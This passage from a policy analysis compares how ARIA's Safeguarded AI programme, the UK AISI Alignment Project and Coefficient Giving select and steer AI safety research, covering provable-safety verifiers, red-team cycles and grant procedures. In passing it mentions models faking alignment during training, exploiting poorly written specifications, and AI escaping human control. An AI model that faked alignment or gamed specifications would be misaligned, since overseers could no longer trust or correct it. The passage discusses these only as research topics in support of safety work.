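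The first reply is weak, because the 6.1 category describes how early the research is, and it also covered IPTO's early computing work. The argument that the military will build AI anyway is stronger, but it assumes that safety research has no effect on how much AI the military uses. One of DARPA's hypotheses for AI Forge is that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. If generals are holding back a system because they do not trust it, making it reliable may lead them to use it. As the critic argued, whether that makes the world safer depends on what they use it for.

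Refusing DARPA's money, however, does not keep the results from the military. The Pentagon can read a published paper whoever paid for it, and AI Forge prefers open licences, so civilians can use its results too. A funder has more influence over which questions researchers ask than over who uses the results. One AI Forge challenge concerns systems that keep learning after release, and DARPA assumes that their benefits in military operations outweigh the risks. A researcher who wanted to test that assumption would probably need a different funder.

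## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

AI safety researchers who like the ARPA model but not its military connections can apply to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is civilian. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began as one programme manager's plan to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In late 2025, he and ARIA's leaders cancelled the plan's largest award, worth £18 million, after two conversations. The episode is good evidence of how fast an agency can redirect a programme that one person runs, and of who loses when it does. It is much weaker evidence about how projects are selected, because it lacks reviewers' scores like ARPA-E's.

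### A Programme Director's powers

Parliament created ARIA through a 2022 Act. The Act lets the agency give particular weight to research that will probably fail but could bring large benefits, and exempts it from the usual rules on public procurement and freedom of information.

ARIA calls its programme managers Programme Directors. Each one directs the review, selection and funding of a set of projects, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), an ARIA call for proposals. Experts inside and outside the agency read the proposals, but they only advise. ARIA judges the projects as a set and expects each to be stronger on some criteria than others. The director must justify the choices internally before they become final, and must withdraw from any decision that involves a conflict of interest. After selection, the director negotiates activities, milestones and budgets with the winners.

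Some critics think ARIA has too much freedom. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that some of these firms had existed for only days before their awards. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, said it was unclear how such awards met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain and that its contracts protect British interests. The dispute was not about Safeguarded AI, but it matters here because outsiders cannot use freedom of information law to scrutinise ARIA, so they depend heavily on what it chooses to publish.

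### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, published his plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, in February 2024. He objected that developers were relying on tests to show that AI systems were safe (Dalrymple, 2024). Evaluators can ask a model only a finite number of questions, and skilled attackers cannot try everything that users will. The faults that tests find are real, but a test that finds none gives very little confidence that a system is safe.

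He wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation in which someone might use the system. If I is the set of those situations, then:

for every situation C in I, the probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ p

A proof can cover every situation in a given set, whereas a test checks only a sample of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

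Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model would describe how power stations, weather and customers behave. Dalrymple's example of a specification, put into words, is:

probability that the AI harms someone who would have been safe had it done nothing < 1 in 10,000

A specification like this involves a moral choice. If blackouts had a 1% chance of injuring someone each year, and the AI prevented all of them but added a new fault with a 0.1% chance of injuring somebody else, the risk of injury would fall tenfold. The AI would still fail the test, because 0.1% is 10 in 10,000. ARIA also invited economists, lawyers and other social scientists to study how such systems should fit into society, including how the people affected should decide which risks to accept.

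The proof comes as a certificate, which is much easier to check than to find. For example, a ball rolling around a bowl loses energy to friction, so if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it will never get out. The hard part is thinking to measure energy, and after that anyone can check the argument. Dalrymple wanted AI systems to look for similar arguments about power grids, and a small, verified program to check them, so that nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof.

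He also considered checking actions one at a time. In this version, the AI may act only if the verifier shows that a backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't show this in time, the backup takes over.

These guarantees all depend on the world model, so Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood fairly well and where small measurement errors would not ruin the forecast. An electricity grid meets these criteria much better than a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

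Beyond safer power grids, Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees, until the world could defend itself against AI that had escaped human control. In his simplified model, countries would have good reason to cooperate if the safe route took less than 15 years and offered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. As an illustration, he put people's current beliefs at 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would shift them to 13 years and 6%. These numbers are assumptions, but they show how he wanted a demonstration on a real grid to change what governments thought possible.

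### The first awards

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each intended to answer a common doubt about the approach.

| Area | The doubt | What ARIA planned to fund | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can state formally what "safe" means in the real world | Mathematical theory, then £14.2 million for software teams | Continued with more money |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI system could not compete with ordinary ones | £18 million for one new non-profit organisation | Cancelled in 2025 |
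| Applications | Nobody would use such a system anyway | £5.4 million for about ten small projects, then two to four full products | Small projects continued; second stage cancelled in 2026 |

Innovate UK Business Connect, a public service that advertises grants, says the £14.2 million was for three to six teams. Its *ARIA* gives the figure for applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams won that money.

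ARIA chose 22 theory projects, listed in its *Safeguarded AI*. Most of the project leaders worked at universities, but two were independent researchers. Together the projects were to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple expected that the theorists might need to change problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. A researcher with an investigator-initiated grant could have ignored the other 21 projects. The arrangement shows that a programme manager can fund quite abstract theory without tying each project to a fixed result, although the theorists still had to serve Dalrymple's overall design.

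The machine learning award was much more centralised. Dalrymple thought this research could help people misuse AI if it leaked, so he wanted it in one secure organisation that would keep most of its results secret. ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly, though they could set up an affiliated non-profit. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a preliminary stage in which up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Teams that missed the first deadline could still get advice from ARIA, but no money, according to Tech Nation.

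### How ARIA stopped its own competition

The main competition opened on 25 June 2025. Applicants had until 1 October to write 30 to 50 pages, including up to 40 on how they would govern, staff and protect the new organisation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) also required at least £3.6 million in outside funding, promised on condition that the team won. Ideally, applicants would also have written commitments from the people they hoped to hire. The winner's work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

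Applicants had to predict how their results would improve over those two years, given general progress in AI. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple had come to think that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations.

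Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably fund none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought of abandoning the selection so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the decision on a call.

ARIA published the interview on 28 November 2025 and later moved the £18 million to the tooling area. Dalrymple wanted to widen the toolkit so it could verify software and hardware as well as controllers for physical systems. His first idea for demonstrating it was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

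Dalrymple needed a colleague to point out that he could stop, although people often describe ARPA agencies as places where one expert decides alone. The decision was fast because three or four people could make it without consulting a panel or a consortium. They also had an easier job than the Human Brain Project's board, because ARIA had not yet signed a contract for the money. ARIA did not change its existing contracts in the tooling area.

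### Whether stopping was right

Dalrymple's reasoning was sound, if incomplete, because a funder with £18 million should not pay for something that much richer companies are about to produce anyway. Later evidence supports part of his forecast. ARIA's 2026 call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

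But the benchmark concerns ordinary software. The cancelled organisation was also supposed to train provably safe controllers for complex physical systems, and a model that is good at proving software correct may not be able to do that. The same argument could count against the new plan, because AI systems that write proofs well may soon write good proof tools too. Dalrymple answered that open tools would make future models more useful, and that AI companies would want to use the tools as training material.

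That answer reverses the original policy on secrecy. Dalrymple had wanted to keep the machine learning work away from people who might misuse it, but he now hoped AI companies would use ARIA's tools to improve their models' formal reasoning. He argued that a proof checker gives better feedback than ordinary software tests, because a model has to prove that its code works in every case, not just those tested. A model could still exploit a badly written specification.

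Faster progress in AI also did not provide a substitute for the organisation itself. ARIA had wanted a well-protected non-profit with a board answerable to the public interest, and had given governance four times as much space in the application as the technical plan. Such an institution may be more valuable if powerful AI is arriving sooner than expected. Under the 2025 timetable, the organisation would also have approved the requirements for ARIA's software in May 2026 and taken over maintaining the code in autumn 2027. When ARIA cancelled the award, the software teams lost their first customer and the future owner of their work. When ARIA revised its plan in 2026, it was still looking for a way to maintain the tools after the programme ends.

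The decision also hurt applicants. They had spent months recruiting people, persuading donors and designing an institution, some of them without any money from ARIA. Good teams may be less willing to put that much effort into ARIA's next large competition. If Dalrymple was right that he would have picked nobody, stopping early at least spared applicants interviews and further waiting. But he had lost faith in the project rather than in particular teams, and a strong proposal might have changed his mind. ARIA's account is an interview with Dalrymple, who made the decision, and it doesn't include any applicants.

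A reviewed grant would probably have protected the applicants better. A panel would have ranked them, and the funder would have been under pressure to pay the winner. The funder would then have committed public money to two years of work that the programme's designer no longer believed in. How to weigh the applicants' protection against that commitment depends mostly on whether his forecast was right, and AI companies have so far proved it right only for the easier half of the work.

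### A new aim and a new director

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second stage of the applications area. The nine teams could finish their current projects, and ARIA considered extending a few, but none would go on to build a full product for a power grid or a supply chain. The original plan had assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI in secure facilities and release only narrower, safer products made with it. ARIA concedes on the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, that this assumption turned out to be wrong.

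Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann replaced him as Programme Director. Like IPTO's early directors, she already believed in the work she inherited. She had worked on the programme since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple, so the change was much less disruptive than hiring someone from outside would have been.

In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on using AI only behind such safeguards had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to damage. This second change is bigger than the first because it affects why the technology was wanted, whereas faster AI had altered who should develop it. Dalrymple had wanted it in order to make an international agreement possible. Without that agreement, a verified grid controller still protects the grid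 but no longer helps persuade anyone to hold back the most powerful AI.

Her judgment about international politics may well be correct. Mathematicians or computer scientists on a review panel could not have assessed it much better than she could, because whether a plan for cooperation between governments is still realistic is not a technical question. But ARIA has published far less about her evidence for this judgment than about Dalrymple's forecast.

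Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application. AI had made the subject urgent, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Fixing such flaws one at a time leaves an unknown number behind. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of them, as HACMS had shown on a small scale. Kathleen Fisher, who had managed HACMS, was by then ARIA's chief executive. She may have made the agency more willing to try formal verification, but Dalrymple had proposed the verified firewall before she took over.

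### Eight-week cycles

ARIA opened the new competition on 20 May 2026 with £20 million. This time it limited proposals to five pages. It planned to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified software, and one independent red team to attack everything they built.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks a blue team builds and verifies a component while the red team watches, and then the red team spends a week trying to break it. In the last week the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA. HACMS gave its teams 18 months between attacks.

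This is very active management, but it does not have to be harsh. When a component breaks, the team learns what to improve, and the target for the next cycle can be harder or easier depending on what AI systems have become able to prove. Eight-week cycles would not suit the mathematical theory in the tooling area, where a researcher might spend that long finding out that an idea does not work. Because ARIA keeps the two kinds of work in separate areas, it can steer one closely without disturbing the other.

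ARIA eventually chose eight projects and gave them £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents. If the teams started on 1 September as planned, the red team's first attacks are due in mid-October 2026, so their work has not been tested yet. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October as the next deadline for proposals, and ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects.

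ARIA gives the programme's total as £59 million, but the published budgets for the preliminary machine learning stage, the applications projects, the software teams and the cybersecurity awards, plus the transferred £18 million, come to about £61 million even without the theory work. Some of these sums probably overlap or ended up smaller than advertised.

Even complete success would leave most of the cost of cyberattacks in place. ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of it comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, compromised suppliers or similar methods. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter encouraging people to apply, Ammann (2026) also admitted that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

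The rest of the programme has so far produced groundwork. One of the nine applications teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining safety certificates for the parts of a larger system. Under the 2025 timetable, the theorists were due to hand their full language definition to the software teams in September 2026.

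The programme is due to end in late 2027, less than four years after Dalrymple published his plan. He had described ARIA's role as fundamental research that might open up new approaches to safety in three to ten years, in contrast to the UK AI Safety Institute's work for current policy. The theorists are still doing that kind of research. But most of the newer funding depends on what AI systems can verify now, and Ammann says the most important applications will come from other people after the programme ends.

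She also lists a question her programme cannot answer, which is whether leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker can reject a false proof from an untrusted AI, but it cannot detect whether an AI that helped write the specification left something out. ARIA's tools therefore depend partly on progress in alignment research, some of which ARIA supports through the Alignment Project's reviewed grants.

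## The Alignment Project and philanthropic calls for AI safety proposals

The Alignment Project is the closest thing in AI safety to a peer-reviewed grant fund with milestones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, leads it, with backing from ARIA, other governments, charities and AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives far more money to the field, but its staff choose what to fund largely at their own discretion, as ARPA programme managers do. Unlike those managers, they then leave the researchers to run the work.

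### Applying to the Alignment Project

Suppose a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety wants to study debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides which is right. The mathematician wants to prove that the honest side can always win under certain conditions.

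The Alignment Project's research agenda gave a lot of space to debate. AISI organised the agenda by academic discipline to attract people from outside the field, and deliberately favoured areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. The funder set the mission but let researchers choose the question, including one outside the agenda, as long as the work would help to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or to design systems that don't attempt them.

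The mathematician starts with an expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows her 500 words for the problem and her approach, 500 for deliverables and dates, and 200 for the budget. She also lists her five most relevant earlier pieces of work. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives the five criteria for judging the expression of interest.

| Criterion | What AISI looks for | How the debate proof might do |
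|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | Well, because debate is on the agenda |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes within the time and budget | She can describe a method but cannot promise a proof |
| Innovation | Originality beyond small improvements to existing work | Well, if nobody has tried her approach |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to practical use | A theorem is tangible, but its use may be years away |
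| Team and resources | Expertise, a track record and a reasonable budget | She has a record in mathematics but none in AI |

If AISI shortlists an applicant, it assigns her a "Research Sponsor", who spends four weeks helping her turn her idea into a full application. A panel that does not include the sponsors then assesses it. This separation is sensible, because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal can hardly judge it impartially. The sponsor does some of what an ARPA-E programme manager does before a competition, but has no vote. Newcomers probably gain most from this help, though a sponsor may also steer an unusual idea towards what AISI already likes.

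If she wins, she signs a standard funding agreement that AISI will not negotiate. She and her sponsor will already have settled how often AISI should check on the work. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after she submits a report on her milestones, and at the end it reviews a final report to check whether she achieved the agreed outcomes. It also offers her an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Under the guidance, AISI monitors and advises, but it manages projects much less actively than ARPA-E does.

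### The first round

The fund attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications, compared with roughly 13% at NIH in 2025.

Most of the selection happened at the first stage. AISI turned down about 700 applicants based on a short form, whereas the expert reviewers and a moderation board rejected only 41 of the full proposals. Of the applicants who reached the shortlist, 59% won funding. The fund is peer-reviewed, but its results depend at least as much on who read the short forms and how carefully.

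AISI had planned to respond to applicants a week after the deadline of 10 September 2025. With 800 applications, that would have meant reading more than 110 a day, although AISI set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply. Shortlisted applicants were to submit full proposals by 15 October and get a decision between 5 and 19 November.

The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, about three months late, though some winners may have heard privately before then. DSIT, AISI's parent department, timed its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, for the last day of an international AI summit in India. The winners came from eight countries, while applications had come from 42.

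The fund had grown from just over £15 million at its launch to £27 million while applicants waited. If AISI spent all £27 million on the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and the original sum would have paid for about 33 grants of that size. AISI has described the money inconsistently. In February it said £27 million was available for alignment research, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said the first round had awarded more than that.

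OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The company said its money would not influence which projects won, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It is reasonable to question this, because the fund's rules let each backer score applications by its own criteria. But OpenAI announced its contribution only the day before the awards, which suggests that it had little part in choosing the first group. It also argued for supporting theoretical work that would still matter if today's main AI methods stopped improving, and a company concerned only with its own products would have little reason to fund that.

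Other conflicts can arise because the field is small. One of the winners was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. Advisers guide the fund's research focus, which is a separate job from scoring proposals. A fund that excluded every expert with an interest in some application would have few left. Having several reviewers and a moderation board helps most in such cases.

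AISI and DSIT said in February that a second round would open in the summer, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this in the spring. But by mid-August AISI had posted a notice on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason for the change.

Rejected applicants therefore cannot revise and resubmit their proposals this year, as they could at NIH. A theorist whose first grant produces a promising partial result also has no scheduled competition in which to ask for more money. For long-horizon research, it is a weakness that the fund might run only once, even if each grant is generous.

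### Milestones for a theorem

The mathematician can promise to attempt a proof and write up what she learns, but she cannot promise a theorem by month 12. An experimenter can meet the feasibility criterion more easily, because he can offer to test a safety method on five AI models and will have something to report whether or not the method works. A reviewer who wants clear "expected outcomes" may reasonably prefer his proposal, even if hers is unlikely to succeed but would be worth much more if it did.

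The actionability criterion raises a different problem, because AISI published two versions of it. On its web page, AISI asked for outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations or the development of safe AI. In the guidance document, it asked only for tangible outputs in line with the fund's research priorities. Those priorities include pure theory, so a theorem would easily qualify under the second version. In both versions, AISI also asked applicants to explain how other people would use the findings and to consider the needs of industry or regulators, but someone working on the foundations of a problem can only guess at these.

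Theoretical work still won funding under these criteria. AISI lists mathematics, learning theory and economics among the winners' fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading a project that uses mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people acting in their own interests produce a good result. They want to apply it to AI systems, which, unlike people, can be built to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model their training will produce.

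AISI chose these projects to illustrate its range, and well-known professors lead them. Reviewers who doubted that the ideas were feasible could have been reassured by the applicants' records. They would have had less reason to trust an unknown theorist with an equally vague plan, and the list of winners does not show how many such people AISI turned down. In experiments on other panels, reviewers marked down novel proposals, so making innovation one of five criteria may not be enough to protect such proposals.

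The milestone reports may be less strict than they sound. AISI's rules require a report before each payment, but they do not say that a missed milestone stops the money. If the mathematician finds a case in her fourth month in which the dishonest side wins the debate, she can report it as a useful discovery and be paid as usual. The monthly report would then be the kind of frequent but lenient check that Manso's model supports.

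But AISI will check in its final assessment whether she met the agreed outcomes, so she would be wise to promise "a report on when honest debaters win" instead of a proof that they do. She could then easily keep the promise whatever she finds, but she could also keep it with mediocre work, which was one of the problems with the Human Brain Project's deliverables.

Payment in arrears is harder on small teams than on theorists in general. If a three-person non-profit spends £25,000 a month, files a report at the end of each month and waits another month for AISI to pay, it will have spent £50,000 before any money arrives, and it will stay about that far behind until the grant ends. A large university can easily cover the gap, but a new organisation may have to borrow or find a donor first.

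AISI says it may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, but applicants have to ask for it. AISI's web page welcomed independent teams, but its guidance required the applicant's organisation to be an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company. A lone researcher would probably have had to find a host organisation.

AISI has good reason to pay in arrears. It is spending public money on groups in several countries, some of them new, and paying afterwards means it loses little if one stops working. But it did not design the rule for alignment research. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the same combination of sponsors, milestone reports and monthly arrears for its Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 for work on AI security and misuse. For a theorist whose costs are mostly a salary, quarterly payments in advance would add little risk for AISI and remove most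 of the difficulty that arrears cause.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), its main open call for technical AI safety research, offered about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good applications arrived. Applicants began with a 300-word form, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. For a small grant, staff expected to need only some further information and a short video call before deciding.

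Grants usually ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. A single project typically lasted six months to two years, but applicants could also ask for money to start a university laboratory or cover a research organisation's general costs. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier version of the same call, Open Philanthropy promised a decision within about two months of an application. In the later version, the two months ran from the full proposal, so the whole process could take noticeably longer.

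The call listed 21 research areas. Staff admitted that they had leaned towards subjects their evaluators knew, and that the list was not meant to rank the areas by their importance to safety. The areas they favoured most were mostly experiments on existing language models, such as testing whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training. They set a high bar for conceptual work on future risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

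This use of discretion is surprising, because advocates of discretion expect it to help unusual ideas. A grantmaker who can ignore reviewers can back a strange proposal but may not want to. The staff may have had good reasons, since a weak conceptual argument can be hard to tell from a strong one, and someone who cannot judge a subject should be reluctant to spend millions on it. AISI did the opposite by looking for areas that others underrated, then relying on specialist reviewers to judge the results.

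Mathematical theory did better than conceptual work. The call included theoretical research on why training leads a model to one solution rather than another, without a warning that the bar for such proposals would be high. Open Philanthropy had also given two grants totalling $1,557,000 for operating expenses to Timaeus, a group that studies this question using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Theorists most need the freedom to change direction when a line of work fails, and money for operating expenses gives them that. Some grants also last longer than the projects in the call. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford about £4.25 million over four years to build a programme on technical AI governance.

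### Bigger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving has since become a much larger funder. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

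The head of this grantmaking gives two main reasons for hurrying. AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and research that starts late would then be of little use. Other donors may also soon bring large sums to the field, and organisations need time to hire people before they can spend that money well.

A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for his new institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new DARPA or ARPA-E programme gets months of study before anyone applies. Coefficient's staff can partly compensate because they follow the same field from one grant to the next, but they cannot learn much about a new institute in 12 days, so they are mostly betting on the founder.

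Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a non-profit set up in June 2026 to work on rigorous alignment research, much of it theoretical. The grant was more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to early July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says six weeks passed between the group's first conversation with Coefficient and confirmation of the grant.

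Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how many good people Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions control how much the organisation grows but leave its researchers free to choose what to prove. The average Alignment Project grant is less than 1% of the size, yet its recipient has to report on milestones every month.

The grant tests whether a discretionary funder will back theory on a large scale. Resolution argues that the time is right because AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theorists have firmer ways to check their results than researchers who try to improve a score in experiments. If so, useful theory could arrive much sooner. But nobody has independently tested that argument at Resolution, which is only a few months old.

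Coefficient does influence its grantees in other ways. It urged several to propose larger budgets, including Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a research placement there, distinguishes "passive" grantmaking, or handling proposals that arrive, from "active" grantmaking, in which staff look for neglected work and pitch it to people who might do it. Fuchs found that DARPA's managers did much the same as active grantmakers before their competitions opened. Unlike Coefficient's staff, DARPA's managers also stay involved in the technical work after the award.

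### Dependence on one funder

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table that people in the field update, lists $400 million in AI safety giving by Coefficient in 2025, across 226 grants. This is somewhat more than Coefficient's own figure. The table lists $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, $30 million for Macroscopic and nothing for the OpenAI Foundation, which makes Coefficient's share about 80% of the four funders' total. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and it may count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

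So much reliance on one organisation's judgement is risky even if its staff are very good. Suppose a promising but odd idea has a 40% chance of appealing to any given funder. If only one funder has money, the idea has a 40% chance of getting started. With four funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is:

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

The numbers are invented, and the benefit shrinks if the four funders consult the same experts or hire from the same small circle. Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will fund a bad or harmful idea. But researchers disagree about which approaches to AI safety will work, so failing to fund a good idea at all is probably the larger danger.

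One of Coefficient's own grantmakers provides some evidence for the worry in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*. The grantmaker calls the organisation's technical strategy "underdeveloped" and writes that if it is not funding something, it may lack the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A researcher in such an area could mistake a refusal for a verdict on the idea when nobody had properly examined it. The grantmaker was also encouraging readers to apply for jobs at Coefficient, and so had a reason to stress how much there was left to do.

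A dominant funder can also limit researchers' freedom without setting any milestones. A group that will need Coefficient's money again in two years has good reason to choose work that Coefficient's staff find promising. An NIH grantee similarly considers what the panel judging her renewal will favour, but that panel has many members. The dependence extends to some news coverage of the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* discloses that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, was the outlet's main funder.

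Coefficient can reply that it became dominant because few others were giving, and that it is trying to change this. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it chose its new name to reflect a growing number of donors, and that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from sources other than its original backer. One of its AI teams plans for powerful AI within a few years, while others prepare for a range of dates. Without quick decisions by a few people, good projects might have gone unfunded.

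The last point is strong, but extra donors do not help much if they all rely on the same advisers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another recruitment post from Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of this money is held up because very few people can find and check projects. Coefficient could examine more ideas if it hired more grantmakers, but researchers it rejected would still need somewhere else to apply.

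Researchers can also apply elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, offered up to $5 million, and possibly more, for research on trustworthy AI in a 2026 call, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The funder bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. If those forecasts are right, Coefficient's share of the four funders' total would fall to about 60%, even though its own giving would more than double.

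The Alignment Project was valuable partly because Coefficient was not among its backers and outside reviewers helped make the decisions. The two still draw on the same people. Redwood's chief executive advises the Alignment Project, and Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, now leads Resolution. But in 2025 a theorist whose work Coefficient's staff did not understand could apply to a different set of reviewers, and without a second round she cannot do so in 2026.

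## What the cases share, and which AI safety research suits which model

A funder can let programme managers or panels choose research, and can then control the work tightly or loosely. The eight cases include all four combinations.

| Case | Who set the question | Who selected the work | How the funder controlled it | How long funding lasted | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
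| ARPA's computing office, 1962–74 | The office's directors | The same directors, with approval from ARPA's head | Loosely at universities, tightly for the ARPANET | Often several years at a time | Strong on what it achieved, weak on why |
| DARPA under milestones | Programme managers and directors | Programme managers | Targets, demonstrations and go/no-go reviews | Five years for speech, ten for Strategic Computing | Good on control, weak on selection |
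| NIH and Howard Hughes | Researchers | Expert reviewers at both | Very little between reviews | Three to five years at NIH; five at Howard Hughes, usually renewed | Strong on how panels score, moderate on the value of time and freedom |
| Human Brain Project | Scientists, answering an EU call | 25 outside experts | Deliverables and regular reviews | Ten years in four phases | Fair on control, slight on selection |
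| ARPA-E | Programme managers | Programme managers, after seeing reviewers' scores | Quarterly ratings and changing milestones | About three years | The best data on managers' choices, but early results only |
| DARPA's programmes on reliable AI | Managers; for AI Forge, companies and agencies | Managers; for AI Forge, a council | Attackers' tests in HACMS; a demonstration in AI Forge | Four and a half years for HACMS, one for AI Forge | Good on HACMS, none yet on AI Forge |
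| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | One Programme Director | The Programme Director | Negotiated milestones, some every eight weeks | Under four years for the whole programme | Good on speed, none yet on results |
| Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving | Researchers, within the funder's mission | Reviewers at the first, staff at the second | Monthly reports at the first, very little at the second | Typically six months to two years for a Coefficient project | Good on procedures, none yet on results |

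The evidence is generally better on control than on selection, because hardly anyone has tracked what happened to rejected proposals. This gap affects ARPA-E's data on managers as much as NIH's data on panels.

Targets worked best when they came close to measuring what the funder wanted and left the method to the researchers, as in speech recognition and HACMS. They worked badly when the funder could set only a substitute for what it wanted, such as a vehicle demonstration or a count of registered users. DARPA's speech researchers found that even a good target did not guarantee a project's survival.

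Decisions were quick where few people had to agree, as at ARIA and Coefficient, and slow in the Human Brain Project. The ARPANET is a partial exception, because its quick approval followed years of discussion. Successful research also needed somebody to take it further. Parts of the military wanted what HACMS produced, whereas ARPA-E eventually had to pay for some of the next stage itself.

### When the ARPA model fits

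Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits research where the mission has measurable sub-goals, the technology is young and has room to improve, and the market will not develop it. They worked out these conditions mainly from DARPA and ARPA-E and did not test them on other funders.

A worthy mission is not enough if nobody can measure progress towards it. NIH's BRAIN Initiative is their example of a poor fit, because it aims to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain and there is no practical way to measure that understanding. By contrast, ARPA-E's grid-storage programme had a cost target so clear that the industry adopted it as a benchmark.

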